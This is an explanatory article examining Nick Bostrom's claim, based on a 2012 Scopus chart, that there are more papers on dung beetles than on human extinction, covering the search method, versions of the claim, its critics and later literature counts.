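# Bostrom's claim that there are more papers on dung beetles than on human extinction

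## The figure in Bostrom's 2013 article

The claim that academics have written more papers on dung beetles than on human extinction goes back to a small bar chart in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). The chart shows how many papers Scopus, a commercial database of academic publications, listed in August 2012 for each of four search terms: "dung beetle", "star trek", "zinc oxalate" (a chemical compound) and "human extinction". Bostrom used it to show how little scholars had written about the end of humanity. Advocates of research on the subject have since repeated the beetle comparison as proof of neglect, and critics have mocked it.

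Bostrom was a professor of philosophy at Oxford from 2008 to 2024. According to his CV, he was also the founding director of the university's Future of Humanity Institute, from 2005 to 2024. His 2013 article appeared in the journal *Global Policy*. He had used dung flies to make a similar point in 2002.

### The argument that the chart serves

The article is a work of moral philosophy about existential risk, and the chart takes up a few square centimetres near its end. Existential risk here means a risk of human extinction, or of permanently and drastically destroying humanity's potential for desirable development. Bostrom sorts such disasters into four classes. Humanity could die out before it reaches technological maturity, which is close to the greatest possible control over nature. It could survive but never reach maturity. It could reach maturity in a way that is badly and irreversibly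 flawed, or reach it in good shape and ruin its prospects afterwards. Only the first class is extinction, so the search term in the chart covers one part of the article's subject, though Bostrom remarks that most earlier discussion had dealt with extinction alone.

Bostrom argues that reducing existential risk should be a dominant priority for anyone who acts out of impersonal concern for humankind, because so many people could live in the future. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and a billion people live on it at any one time, there will be 10^18 years of human life, or about 10^16 lives of a century each. A project that lowers the chance of losing this future by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8, has an expected gain of 10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives. That is a hundred times the gain from a project that saves a million people for certain. Bostrom regards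 10^16 lives as a conservative estimate. If humanity's descendants settle other star systems and run minds on computers, he estimates that there could be 10^52 lives of ordinary length.

Bostrom says his arithmetic assumes that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it takes place or whether the person already exists. Someone who thinks we owe nothing to people who may never be born can reject the last assumption, and without it the numbers are much smaller. Bostrom replies that other moral outlooks also give reasons to prevent an existential catastrophe, such as a duty to hand on what earlier generations left us, though he accepts that they may give it a lower priority. He also treats his conclusion as a rule of thumb, not an absolute principle. He reports that people who have looked into the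 risk of such a catastrophe typically put the total for this century at 10 to 20 per cent, and he warns that these estimates rely heavily on subjective judgement.

The chart appears under the heading "Barriers to thought and action". Given how valuable the study of existential risk may be, Bostrom writes, "it is striking how little academic attention these issues have received" compared with other topics that are "less important". Scopus can supply a rough count of the papers on each topic. No database could confirm or refute the ranking of human extinction above beetles and Star Trek, which rests entirely on the moral argument of the preceding pages. In an endnote to the quoted sentence, Bostrom concedes that a good deal of research bears on particular existential risks.

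He then suggests why the subject had attracted so few people. It cuts across disciplines, and the largest risks do not lend themselves to what he calls "plug-and-play" research methods. Safety from extinction is also a public good on an extreme scale, because nearly all of the beneficiaries would live in the future and cannot pay anyone today to protect them. He thinks more money might not fix this, because researchers in established disciplines could steer it towards minor risks that they already know how to study, or it could go to global catastrophic risks that pose little existential risk. (A global catastrophic risk is one that could kill a significant fraction of all people or seriously harm well-being worldwide, whether or not anyone survives.) A few paragraphs later he adds the more innocent explanation that many of the key ideas were quite new and the field had started late.

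### How Scopus produces a count

Scopus, a database owned by the publisher Elsevier, holds records of journal articles, books and conference papers. Each record gives the title and authors, and usually an abstract, keywords and a list of references. By July 2014, two years after Bostrom's search, Scopus contained 54 million records going back to 1823, according to Elsevier's *Scopus Quick Reference Guide* (2014). When a user searches for a term, Scopus lists the matching records and shows how many there are. This hit count includes every matching record, whatever its subject. An engineering paper that compares a new medical scanner to a gadget from Star Trek would add one to the "star trek" bar, as would a study of the television series.

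A Scopus search for *human extinction* without quotation marks returns records that contain both words anywhere, so it would include a paper on human hunters and the extinction of the mammoth. An exact-phrase search returns only records that contain the quoted words in that order. The labels under Bostrom's bars are all in double quotation marks, which suggests that he searched for exact phrases, although he does not say so.

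In Scopus, a search for a phrase in double quotation marks is slightly looser than the name "exact phrase" implies. According to the 2014 guide, the closest in date to Bostrom's search, it also finds plurals, with some exceptions, and ignores symbols such as hyphens, so "heart-attack" also finds "heart attacks". A phrase in curly brackets finds only the precise string of characters. Elsevier still makes this distinction and, in *Search Tips*, a help page from October 2025, calls the double-quoted kind a "loose phrase". If the rules were the same in 2012, and Bostrom typed the terms as he printed them, his search for "dung beetle" also found papers that mention only "dung beetles". Entomologists tend to write about the animals in the plural, so a strict search for the singular would have missed many of these papers.

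The count also depends on which fields Scopus searches. A Scopus page archived in January 2009 offered a quick search of titles, abstracts, keywords and author names. Elsevier explains in *How can I best use the Advanced search?*, a help page from 2024, that a phrase entered there without a field code is searched for in all fields, including the titles of the works each paper cites. An article on climate policy that never mentions human extinction would then count as a hit if it cites a paper with the phrase in its title. The two searches can therefore give different totals for the same phrase. Neither covers the body of the article, because Scopus is a database of abstracts and citations. The quick search would therefore miss an article that discusses human extinction at length but refers only to "the end of humanity" in its title, abstract and keywords.

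### Two versions of the chart

Bostrom circulated the paper before the journal printed it. A LessWrong post of December 2011, *Bostrom, "Existential Risk Prevention as the Most Important Task for Humanity"*, links to a version with that title and mentions an earlier one, "The Concept of Existential Risk". The counts in the chart date from August 2012, so they must be a later addition. They first appear in a preprint, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2012), which is marked as forthcoming in *Global Policy*. The chart changed between the 2012 draft and the 2013 article, but the sentence that introduces it is the same apart from the figure number.

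| | 2012 draft | 2013 article |
|---|---|---|
| First bar | "dung beetle" | "dung beetle" |
| Second bar | "snowboarding" | "star trek" |
| Third bar | "zinc oxalate" | "zinc oxalate" |
| Fourth bar | "human extinction" | "human extinction" |
| Top of the vertical axis | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| Date given for the counts | August 2012 | August 2012 |
| Figure number | 5 (the second figure 5 in the draft) | 6 |

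Snowboarding and Star Trek therefore never appear in the same chart. Retellings often list them together anyway, so someone must have merged the two versions or copied from a person who had.

When the paper came out, the magazine Popular Science covered it in *Oxford Institute Forecasts The Possible Doom Of Humanity*. The article gave "dung beetles" and "snowboarding" as the examples, so its writer was evidently using the draft's chart or a copy of it. The writer also took Bostrom to be complaining of "far too many papers" on such topics. Neither the draft nor the published paper contains that complaint. Bostrom's point was that existential risk got too little attention.

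The change of axis is harder to interpret. Both captions give the same month, so the three terms that appear in both charts should have the same counts. Perhaps snowboarding had the tallest bar in the draft, and the scale could shrink once it was removed. Bostrom may also have rerun the searches, or the journal may have redrawn the chart with different settings.

### What Bostrom did not report

Neither chart has numbers on its bars, so readers have to estimate their heights from an axis with marks 200 apart. Anyone who quotes a precise count or ratio from August 2012 is therefore quoting an estimate. The axis does show that none of the four terms in the 2013 chart can have had more than about 1,000 papers, which is roughly one in 50,000 of the records Scopus held two years later.

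A one-line note with the caption, "Academic prioritisation", describes the bars as the number of academic papers "on various topics", but each bar shows how many records matched a phrase. The note names the database and the month but gives no other details of the search, such as which fields Bostrom searched. The most likely guess is the quick search of titles, abstracts and keywords, if that was still the default in 2012 and he did not change it. The choice of fields may have affected the four bars differently. For example, zinc oxalate is a chemical, and according to Elsevier's 2024 description, a keyword search in Scopus also covers a separate field for chemical names. A paper could match in that field even if its authors did not choose the compound as a keyword.

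He does not give a range of years either. Without a date filter, a Scopus search covers every year in the database, so the bars would show output accumulated over many decades rather than what researchers were working on in 2012. Such a total favours old subjects over new ones, and Bostrom describes the study of existential risk as new. It is also unclear what he counted as a paper. Scopus includes editorials, letters, book chapters and corrections, which a user who wants only research articles has to filter out.

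A larger gap is that the chart uses only one phrase for each subject, which suits some subjects better than others. A chemist who works on zinc oxalate will almost always call it that, but someone who writes about human extinction might instead call it "existential risk", "extinction of the human species", "omnicide" or "doomsday". Bostrom's own article uses several of these terms, but he does not report searching for any of the alternatives. The 2019 forum post *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?*, which repeated the exercise using Google Scholar, added "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" to one of its searches.

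Finally, Bostrom doesn't say in either the draft or the journal version how he chose his comparisons, whether he tried others and dropped them, or why Star Trek replaced snowboarding between the two, and he does not seem to have explained it anywhere else. Presumably he wanted topics that would strike readers as trivial or obscure, and the dung flies of 2002 may have suggested the beetles. With many thousands of possible topics, it would have been easy to find three with more papers than "human extinction", and probably just as easy to find three with fewer.

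## Earlier and later versions of the claim

Bostrom had been comparing research on existential risk with research on dung-eating insects for about ten years before he published the chart. His first version was about a fly and gave no count of papers.

### The dung fly

The claim first appears in Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* whose first version dates from 2001. In a section headed "Raise the profile of existential risks", he calls for more research. He admits that researchers always say this about their own field, but insists that "in this instance it is really true". As evidence, he says only that scholars have written more about "the life-habits of the dung fly" than about existential risks. He cites no source and doesn't mention searching the literature.

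The line reads like a joke with a serious purpose. If Bostrom wanted it to be accurate, the fly was a shrewd choice. Biologists have studied the yellow dung fly closely since around 1970 because it is convenient for research on mating and competition between males.

Whether the sentence was true depends on what counts as work on existential risks. Bostrom was still introducing the category in this paper ("I shall call these existential risks"), so few other scholars can have written about it under that name. If only work on the category as a whole counts, he was almost certainly right. But his list of existential risks includes nuclear war, and later in the paper he declines to discuss how to prevent it because there is already "a vast literature on the related strategic and political issues". If that literature counts, there was surely more work on existential risks than on the dung fly.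 The narrow reading also fits poorly with the surrounding passage, where he asks for research that includes "detailed studies of particular aspects of specific risks", a description that would cover many studies of nuclear war.

Earlier in the paper, Bostrom makes the more careful claim that it is surprising "how little systematic work has been done in this area". This is easier to defend than the claim about the fly because scattered studies of single dangers don't refute it, but it is much less memorable. He suggests three reasons for the shortage: many of the gravest risks come from future technologies that people have only recently begun to understand, the subject is speculative and crosses disciplines, and people dislike thinking seriously about something so depressing.

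### All the beetles

In the next version, apparently from before the 2012 chart, Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, his colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute, remarked in a personal communication that there were orders of magnitude more papers on Coleoptera than on "human extinction". "Our Delicate Future: Handle with Care", an article on the website of the magazine GOOD, reported the remark, and the passage survives as a quotation in an online discussion. The passage includes a suggestion to check the claim on Google Scholar, where "coleoptera" got 245,000 hits and "human extinction" fewer than 1,200, a ratio of more than 200 to 1.

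The passage credits Bostrom and Sandberg only with the general remark, so the two figures may come from someone else's search. Readers could at least try to reproduce these figures, whereas the chart has no numbers on its bars. However, the Google Scholar search, unlike the chart, is undated.

It is much weaker as a comparison. Coleoptera is the scientific name for the whole order of beetles, not, as the passage says, the study of them. Entomologists have described more than 300,000 beetle species. *Dung Beetle: The Cradle of Diversity*, in the magazine Atmos, puts the number of dung beetle species at more than 7,000, or roughly 2 per cent of the total. If papers were spread evenly across species, dung beetles would account for about 5,700 of the 245,000 hits, and the ratio to "human extinction" would drop from more than 200 to 1 to about 5 to 1. Papers are not spread evenly, and dung beetles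 may well get more than their share, so the calculation only shows how much of the ratio could come from choosing an entire order of insects.

The search term "Coleoptera" pushes the number up further. Entomologists usually put the order and family in brackets after an insect's name, as in "Coleoptera: Scarabaeidae", so the word appears in papers on weevils, ladybirds and timber pests that aren't about beetles as a group. Google Scholar also searches the full text of many works, so a survey of insects in a wheat field can count as a hit because of one line in a species list. Writers on the end of humanity don't routinely label their papers "human extinction".

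A broad comparison still has some merit. In the comments on the 2019 forum post *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?*, one reader first wondered whether dung beetles were an unusually popular research topic, and whether antelopes or sea urchins would make the graph look less extreme. The reader then pointed out that existential risk is more or less an entire field, so it might be fairer to compare it with all papers about animals, or all of biology. On that view, Coleoptera is too narrow, if anything. But the GOOD passage compares the standard label for an order of animals with a single phrase that people working on existential risk may or may not use, rather than comparing two fields.

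In the 2012 chart, Bostrom narrowed the comparison to "dung beetle". The term seems to combine "dung" from one earlier version with "beetle" from the other, although he has not said that he arrived at it this way. The change reduced the contrast but improved the evidence, because a paper that contains the phrase "dung beetle" is quite likely to be about dung beetles.

### Sandberg's sentence in Vox

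Popular Science had picked up the draft's chart when the paper came out. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at the American news site Vox, later retold the claim more sympathetically. In the part of her article quoted in the 2019 forum post, she cites Sandberg as writing that there are "more academic papers on dung beetles than the fate of H. sapiens" and calls this "a bizarre state of affairs". According to the EA Forum's entry *Kelsey Piper*, she joined Vox in September 2018, and the forum post uses data from 4 February 2019, so her article must have appeared between those dates.

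The count behind the sentence was almost certainly Bostrom's. The forum post reproduces a graph from what its author calls "the paper Piper picked", then mentions Scopus and says that Google Scholar gives similar results for 2012. These details fit both versions of Bostrom's chart, so it hardly matters here which one Piper used. The counts were more than six years old when she wrote. The graph is evidence only of what Piper relied on. Sandberg may have been working from memory, and he had been making this sort of comparison with Bostrom for years.

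Piper attributes the gap to the difficulty of reducing the risks, which takes more careful development of new technology, measures to keep unsafe systems out of use, and agreements between countries. Since these are all "uphill battles", she writes, it is no wonder that studying dung beetles is more rewarding. The difficulty of getting governments to agree on a treaty may explain why the world does little about a danger, but not why academics publish few papers on it, since a hard problem, if anything, gives them more to write about. Bostrom's explanations in 2002 and 2013 deal more directly with research.

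*Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?* calls "A Google search for X returns Y results" a lazy cliché that is almost totally uninformative in most places, but makes an exception for this claim because it came from Sandberg. The post then runs new searches. A reader who had seen the comparison in the 2002 paper, GOOD, *Global Policy* and Vox could easily have taken these for four separate observations, but all four go back to Bostrom, Sandberg or both.

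By then the comparison was familiar to people interested in existential risk. One commenter on the post welcomed simple fact-checks like this, "in particular on often-quoted facts".

### How the wording drifted

| Version | Insects | Humanity | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 paper | the life-habits of the dung fly | existential risks | none |
| GOOD article | the word "coleoptera" | the phrase "human extinction" | Google Scholar, undated |
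| 2012 draft and 2013 article | the phrase "dung beetle" | the phrase "human extinction" | Scopus, August 2012 |
| Sandberg, as quoted in Vox | dung beetles | the fate of *H. sapiens* | probably the Scopus count |

The first detail lost from the claim was its date. Bostrom's chart shows counts made in one month, but Sandberg's sentence is in the present tense, and Piper treated it as a description of the world in 2018 or 2019. The date matters because a young field can grow a great deal in six years. The forum post's author wondered whether research on existential risk might be catching up under the influence of effective altruism, a movement that promotes such research, and so searched for papers from 2018 onwards.

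Sandberg's version also dropped the quotation marks around "human extinction", which made the claim about a subject rather than a phrase. "The fate of *H. sapiens*" is a far larger subject than extinction. Taken literally, it includes population forecasts, much of the research on climate change, the strategic literature on nuclear war, and speculation about how humans will evolve. Bostrom's chart doesn't measure any of that. Sandberg presumably meant extinction and chose the Latin name to match the beetles, but a Vox reader couldn't have known that the claim was based on a database search for the phrase "human extinction".

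Finally, retellers turned a count of search results into a claim about research as a whole. They are only partly to blame, since Bostrom's own note to the chart had already presented the hits as papers on each topic. Anyone who accepted that description and didn't mention Scopus, which covers much of the academic literature but not all of it, would arrive at something close to Sandberg's sentence.

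The broad claim came before the searches, so it did not simply start as a careful finding and grow looser as people repeated it. In 2002 Bostrom was already making a claim about all scholarly work on a subject, without evidence. The later searches supported a narrower claim about how often certain words appear in certain databases. Sandberg's sentence is as sweeping as the one about the dung fly, but by the time it appeared in Vox, a graph seemed to support it.

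## Whether the comparison shows neglect: the argument and its critics

A count of papers cannot show neglect by itself. Neglect means that a topic gets less attention than its importance warrants, so anyone who alleges it has to say how important the topic is and what more attention would achieve. Bostrom does not lay the argument out in steps, but his 2013 article supplies most of the parts. At its strongest it runs as follows:

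1. Human extinction would be far worse than any disaster that leaves enough survivors to recover.
2. The chance of extinction is large enough to matter, and research could lower it.
3. Scholars have done little of this research.
4. The first researchers on a subject usually achieve more than later ones, because they can take the easiest and most important questions.

If all of this is true, one more researcher would do an unusual amount of good by working on extinction. Bostrom comes close to saying so when he suggests that funding analysis of a wide range of existential risks may be the most cost-effective way to reduce them. The chart is relevant only to the claim that little research exists.

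Bostrom borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit to explain how bad extinction would be. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed most people see the bigger difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because only the second rules out all the generations that could have followed.

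The value of reducing extinction risk depends heavily on whether Parfit was right that future people count. Bostrom's hypothetical project, which lowers the risk by one millionth of one percentage point, saves 100 million lives in expectation if they do, but 80 if only the roughly eight billion people alive today count.

The small size of the literature matters much less than whether future people count. If each doubling of a literature adds the same amount of useful knowledge, the next paper in a field with 100 papers is worth ten times as much as the next paper in a field with 1,000. That advantage matters, but counting future people instead of ignoring them changes the result by a factor of more than a million. On Bostrom's arithmetic, extinction would deserve more research even if it had as many papers as dung beetles. The number of papers matters more to people who reject that arithmetic,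 since for them a tenfold advantage could decide between extinction and another good cause.

### Whether more research would help

Perhaps scholars write little about extinction because there is little they can usefully find out. The barriers Bostrom lists, such as the lack of ready-made methods, could also explain this, since they would deter academics even if the answers were valuable. He adds that some of the subject's foundations are unsettled. One problem is that nobody can observe a world in which humanity has died out, so our long record of survival may make fatal disasters look rarer than they are. Another is how to value people who may never exist. Entomologists can publish on beetles without resolving comparable problems.

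Bostrom argues in the article that the world does too little to prevent extinction partly because safety from extinction is a public good. This explains the small number of papers on extinction less well, because knowledge of how beetles navigate is also a public good, and universities pay for it anyway.

All this makes a shortage of research believable, but it doesn't show that the missing research would succeed. Bostrom himself warns that clumsy attempts to preempt speculative dangers could backfire. Governments might use the alarm to justify aggression, costly security bureaucracies or limits on civil liberties, which could produce a net increase in existential risk.

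In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) make this worry central. They call the danger that the field will recommend harmful measures "response risk" and consider it high at present. They blame an approach that defines an existential catastrophe by the loss of future value, which they trace largely to Bostrom. Under his definition, a billion years of sustainable and equitable life without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would accept this. They want researchers to study extinction separately from the ethics of extinction, and to involve the public in judging which risks are worth taking.

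If these critics are right, a shortage of papers is a poor reason to produce more of the same kind. But they don't deny the shortage, and they call the growing academic study of human extinction "commendable and overdue". Their praise carries some weight because they reject much of the moral case for that study.

### The complaint about condescension

Critics of the field have mostly objected to its ethics and methods, and entomologists seem not to have responded to the beetle comparison. The sharpest response came in April 2013 from a Popular Science writer, who found Bostrom "a bit high-handed" and the comparison "amusingly wrong-headed", arguing that somebody will make a life's work of any topic that exists. The writer was otherwise friendly, applauding the effort to recruit researchers and asking only that Bostrom drop the "pointless criticism of other legitimate avenues of research".

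A BBC article that the Oxford Martin School put on its website, *How are humans going to become extinct?*, also used the 2012 draft's snowboarding example. It said that scholars had published more papers on snowboarding than on human extinction "last year", which is a mistake because neither version of the chart limits the count to one year.

Bostrom doesn't ask anyone to stop studying beetles. In an endnote, he suggests a trade-off between fears, in which people who worry more about existential risk might worry less about smaller dangers, such as the occasional terrorist attack. Fewer beetle papers would be unlikely to lead to more extinction papers, because an entomologist who lost a grant for dung beetles would probably look for one to study another insect.

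The complaint about tone still has some basis. Bostrom titled the chart "Academic prioritisation", which suggests that scholars had compared the topics and chosen dung beetles over human extinction. He also called the other topics "less important" without saying what any of them is good for.

### What dung beetles are good for

Dung beetles are useful in many ways, especially on farms. Dung left on pasture reduces the grazing available to cattle and holds nutrients that the soil could use. *Spatial and temporal trends in dung beetle research* (Hemmings et al., 2025) cites an estimate that livestock excrete 60 to 95 per cent of the nutrients in the plants they eat. Dung also shelters the young of pest flies and of worms that infect cattle.

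Dung beetles eat dung, break it up and, in many species, bury it. This returns fouled pasture to grazing, as Stanbrook-Buyer, Bhat and King (2024) explain in *Economic value of dung removal by dung beetles in US sub-tropical pastures*. It also moves nutrients into the soil, where they feed the plants that cattle eat, and deprives flies and worms of a place to develop. Hemmings and colleagues add that the beetles let air into the dung, which disturbs the oxygen-free conditions that gas-producing microbes need and so changes the mix of greenhouse gases the dung gives off. Species that dig tunnels help the soil hold water, which makes drought easier on plants.

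Beynon, Wainwright and Christie (2015) put a price on some of this in *The application of an ecosystem services framework to estimate the economic value of dung beetles to the U.K. cattle industry*. Their total is about £367 million a year, or £37.42 per cow on conventional farms and £43.47 on organic ones. More than half of it comes from the control of parasitic gut disease. They also estimate that schemes to protect the beetles could save the industry another £40.2 million a year. They warn that these figures rest on many assumptions and could be too high or too low.

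Such valuations also tend to follow the available data. In *The Economic Value of Ecological Services Provided by Insects*, Losey and Vaughan (2006) valued dung burial and three other services. They said they chose these four because data and a method of calculation existed, not because they were the most important.

A good share of beetle research has no obvious use on a farm. Hemmings and colleagues used software to sort the literature into 20 topics, including navigation, sexual selection and the naming of new species as well as soil health and the effects of veterinary drugs. Research on what beetles do for ecosystems has grown the most, from a minor topic before the 2000s to the most common one over the following two decades.

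Bostrom can accept all of this. Dung beetles can be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year to British farmers and still matter less than human extinction, as his argument requires. Even someone who gives future people no weight can agree, because extinction would kill everyone alive, including those farmers. It is harder to say whether the next paper on extinction would do more good than the next paper on a topic such as a cattle drug that poisons beetles. The beetle paper might change what vets prescribe within a few years, while the extinction paper addresses a far larger problem but very probably has a much smaller chance of affecting it.

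### Research that never mentions human extinction

A more damaging objection is that a search for "human extinction" misses most of the work on things that could cause it. Someone who models a pandemic or tracks asteroids has little reason to use the phrase. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, points out that even specialists in extinction often use other terms.

Bostrom acknowledges the problem in endnote 30 of the 2013 article (the draft has the same note). He writes that scholarly treatments of existential risk as such, "or even of human-extinction risk, are rare", but grants that "a great deal of academic literature" bears on individual existential risks, or on questions relevant to many of them, and that some recent books take a broad look at global catastrophic risks. In 2002 he had already called the literature on preventing nuclear war "vast". The concession is quite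 large, and readers who see only the chart will miss it.

The works Bostrom cites in the endnote suggest that searching for "human extinction" is a reasonable way to find work on extinction itself but a bad way to find work on large disasters in general. His four examples of work on existential or extinction risk as such are his own 2002 paper, a book by John Leslie, an article by Jason Matheny and a work by Wells. At least the first three have the phrase in their titles or subtitles. The broader books he cites include Richard Posner's *Catastrophe*, Jared Diamond's *Collapse* and Cass Sunstein's *Worst-Case Scenarios*, none of which has the phrase in its title.

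Parfit's comparison helps decide whether work on large disasters counts as work on human extinction. Most people who study nuclear war want to prevent it or limit the damage, and would want this just as much if they knew that some people would survive. Bostrom is asking which disasters could kill everyone or prevent a recovery. He pointed out in 2002 that a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, for instance, would not be an existential risk, and that the effects of a much larger war on the climate were not well known. A large literature on deterrence might contain very little about whether anyone would be alive ten years after such a war.

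This reply works for the question of what scholars know about extinction, but it is much weaker for the question of what they have done to prevent it. A treaty that prevents a nuclear war also prevents any extinction the war would have caused, even if the people who devised it never thought about extinction.

Bostrom also answers that the well-studied dangers are mostly the smaller ones. He thinks an asteroid or a supervolcano is extremely unlikely to end humanity within a century, and in 2002 he called nuclear war and comet strikes "mere preludes" to the risks of the coming century. In 2013 he listed the more important areas as machine superintelligence, advanced molecular nanotechnology, totalitarianism, future advances in synthetic biology, and the possibility that we live in a simulation. If he is right, a large literature on nuclear strategy does little to fill the gap in research on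 human extinction. But the claim of neglect then depends on his ranking of the risks, and he admits that nobody can assign precise probabilities to the speculative scenarios near the top.

Counting every paper relevant to human extinction isn't a good alternative. Climate change appears on most lists of global dangers, and some dung beetle papers are about greenhouse gases, so a broad enough search would count the same paper under both topics.

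### Papers and effort

Even a perfect count of papers would measure only academic attention. Governments spend money on nuclear diplomacy, disease surveillance and asteroid tracking, and most of this work never becomes a journal article. The person who repeated the searches in 2019 guessed that people outside science put far more time and money into human extinction than into dung beetles.

One of Bostrom's own endnotes gives an example of extinction research that a search of academic journals would probably miss, because it came from a government weapons programme. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific head of the Manhattan Project, ordered a study of whether the explosion could set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. Bostrom thinks the resulting report may be the first quantitative assessment of the risk of human extinction.

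A field can also have more funding than its number of papers suggests. Cremer and Kemp call existential risk research a relatively small field, but report that its institutions have received hundreds of millions of dollars from philanthropists. The number of papers is not a very good measure of influence either. *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, an account of Oxford's work written for the UK's national assessment of university research, reports that government departments and major insurance companies asked Bostrom for advice, and that his ideas drew a huge amount of public attention.

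In Bostrom's defence, the sentence that introduces the chart is about "academic attention", and papers are a fair, if crude, measure of that. Academic research also has advantages over government work, because outsiders can read and criticise it and a scholar can spend years on a danger that falls outside every ministry's remit. Much official spending would go ahead even if extinction were impossible, because wars and epidemics would still be worth preventing. Bostrom similarly suggests that Cold War peace activists might have been about as concerned if someone had guaranteed that humanity would survive.

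### The choice of beetles

The last problem is Bostrom's choice of dung beetles. He compared a whole field with one group of insects, and that group isn't a typical obscure topic, which makes the contrast more striking. Hemmings and colleagues describe scientific interest in dung beetles as significant for such a small group, and attribute it to their unusual way of life and their value to ecosystems and people.

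The choice of dung beetles doesn't matter if the claim is only that scholars don't divide their attention in proportion to importance, since one clear example is enough to show that. But few people believe that they do. Academics choose topics based on curiosity, training, grants and the availability of good methods, so specialists in almost any small field, such as a rare fatal disease, could make a similar chart showing more papers on a less important subject.

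The Oxford University Museum of Natural History complains that dung beetles are "relatively unknown, despite their huge ecological and economic value", and less well known than bees. The museum and Bostrom may both be right that their subjects get too little attention. A funder choosing between the two fields would have to estimate what another researcher could accomplish in each, and the number of existing papers is only a small part of that estimate.

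The chart supports the narrow claim that in 2012 few academics were writing about human extinction as a subject in its own right. Endnote 30 contains the same point, and Cremer and Kemp in effect agree. The chart does not show that people cared more about beetles than about human survival, or that scholars had ignored the dangers that might cause extinction. Whether scholars *should* have written more about extinction depends on how much future people count and whether the research would work, and Scopus has no data on either question.

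## Whether the gap has closed

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of Bostrom's August 2012 Scopus search, so the current ratio for his exact phrases is unknown. Other counts suggest that "dung beetle" still gets more hits than "human extinction". The field of existential and global catastrophic risk has produced far fewer papers in total than dung beetle research, but may now be close to it in yearly output. If all work on possible causes of extinction counts, it far exceeds dung beetle research, as does work on AI safety alone.

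### The 2019 recount

The forum post *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?* comes closest to repeating Bostrom's comparison. It reports a Google Scholar search from February 2019 for works from 2018 onwards, or about 13 months of output.

| Google Scholar search | Results | Dung beetle results for each risk result |
|---|---|---|
| "dung beetle" or "dung beetles" | 1,830 | – |
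| "human extinction" | 449 | 4.1 |
| the same, or "existential risk", or "global catastrophic risk" | 940 | 1.9 |
| the same, or any of several natural hazards | 1,180 | 1.6 |

The search terms for natural hazards were "asteroid detection", "supervolcano" and "gamma ray burst", with "gamma ray burst" counted only in works that also contained "human", "injury" or "danger". Adding two phrases for the same subject halved the ratio, so much of the original gap came from the choice of words. Some other phrases were useless. "Catastrophic risk" without "global" is insurance jargon for hurricanes and droughts, and "mass extinction" returned a huge number of papers, nearly all about natural history.

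The author then excluded works that Google Scholar lists only because other works cite them. This cut the beetle results from 1,830 to 1,080 but hardly affected the longest risk search, which now led with 1,180. That lead disappeared once irrelevant papers were discounted. In a sample from both searches, every beetle paper was about dung beetles, but many of the risk papers had nothing to do with existential risk, including physics papers that matched "gamma ray burst". The post doesn't give the share of irrelevant papers, but if all the beetle papers were relevant, the risk search would fall behind once more than about 8 per cent of its results were not.

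The setting also affects the comparisons with the shorter searches. The longest search should contain every result of the shorter ones, so if it barely shrank, they can't have lost many results either. Without bare citations, dung beetles therefore led "human extinction" by about 2.4 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, and led the three risk phrases together by only 1,080 to roughly 940.

This is the most recent direct evidence on the exact phrase, and it is nearly eight years old. Use of "human extinction" would have had to grow two to four times as much as research on dung beetles since then to close the gap. Recent interest in AI makes that possible, but it's a lot of growth to assume without a count.

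### Two reviews of the literature

Researchers have since counted the two literatures more carefully, but separately. For their 2025 review, Hemmings and colleagues collected 4,145 peer-reviewed articles on dung beetles published up to January 2024. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) reports 3,437 documents that mention "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk" in OpenAlex, an open database of academic publications similar in scope to Scopus.

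| | Dung beetles | Existential and global catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the records | Scopus and others | OpenAlex |
| End of the period | January 2024 | 3 July 2024 |
| Types of document | peer-reviewed articles | all types, including books |
| Total | 4,145 | 3,437 |
| From Scopus alone | 3,140 | no Scopus search |
| Left after filtering | – | 1,105 |

The dung beetle total is 708 higher than the risk total. The risk total is 297 higher than the number of Scopus articles on dung beetles. Neither difference means much, because the risk total includes every document that uses one of two phrases, whatever its subject.

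Jehn and colleagues searched titles, abstracts and, where OpenAlex had them, full texts, so a single mention in the body of a paper was enough for it to be counted. "Existential risk" also has other meanings, such as a threat to one patient's life. But they didn't search for "human extinction", so the total leaves out papers that use Bostrom's phrase but neither of theirs.

They removed many of the false positives in stages. Software linked documents that cite the same works and sorted them into clusters. The team discarded documents that shared few or no references with the rest, along with clusters of five or fewer documents. They then read titles and abstracts, dropped eight clusters that most of the team judged irrelevant, and dropped three more after a closer look. This left 1,105 documents, just under a third of the original number. The dung beetle collection is almost four times as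 large.

The smaller figure is also an imperfect count of relevant papers. It still includes papers that mention the risks in passing, and most studies in the pandemic cluster use "existential risk" as a general term for danger, not in Bostrom's sense. The filtering could also remove good papers with unusual reference lists. The team checked some of the discarded documents by hand and found a few important enough to discuss.

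Yearly output shows better than total output whether the gap is closing, since the dung beetle total includes decades when the other field did not exist. Jehn and colleagues report about 10 documents in 2010 and more than 150 in 2023 in the clusters they kept. If all 4,145 dung beetle articles had appeared between 2000 and 2023, they would average 173 a year. The real average for that period is lower because some of the articles are older, although output in the most recent years was probably above that average. So the two fields may well have been within a factor of two of each other by 2023, with dung beetles more likely to be ahead.

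Some of the rise on the risk side only reflects the growth of academic publishing. *Reproducibility* (2025) reports that yearly publications rose by 26 per cent in biomedical and clinical research between 2019 and 2024, and by 72 per cent, or about 11 per cent a year, in information and computer science. Documents on the risk side rose from 10 to 150 in 13 years, or about 23 per cent a year. This is much faster than either field, as expected from such a small starting number. Jehn and colleagues see a similar trend in a separate bibliography that includes only papers researchers have tagged as relevant by hand, so false positives are unlikely to explain most of the growth.

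### AI safety and the wider literature

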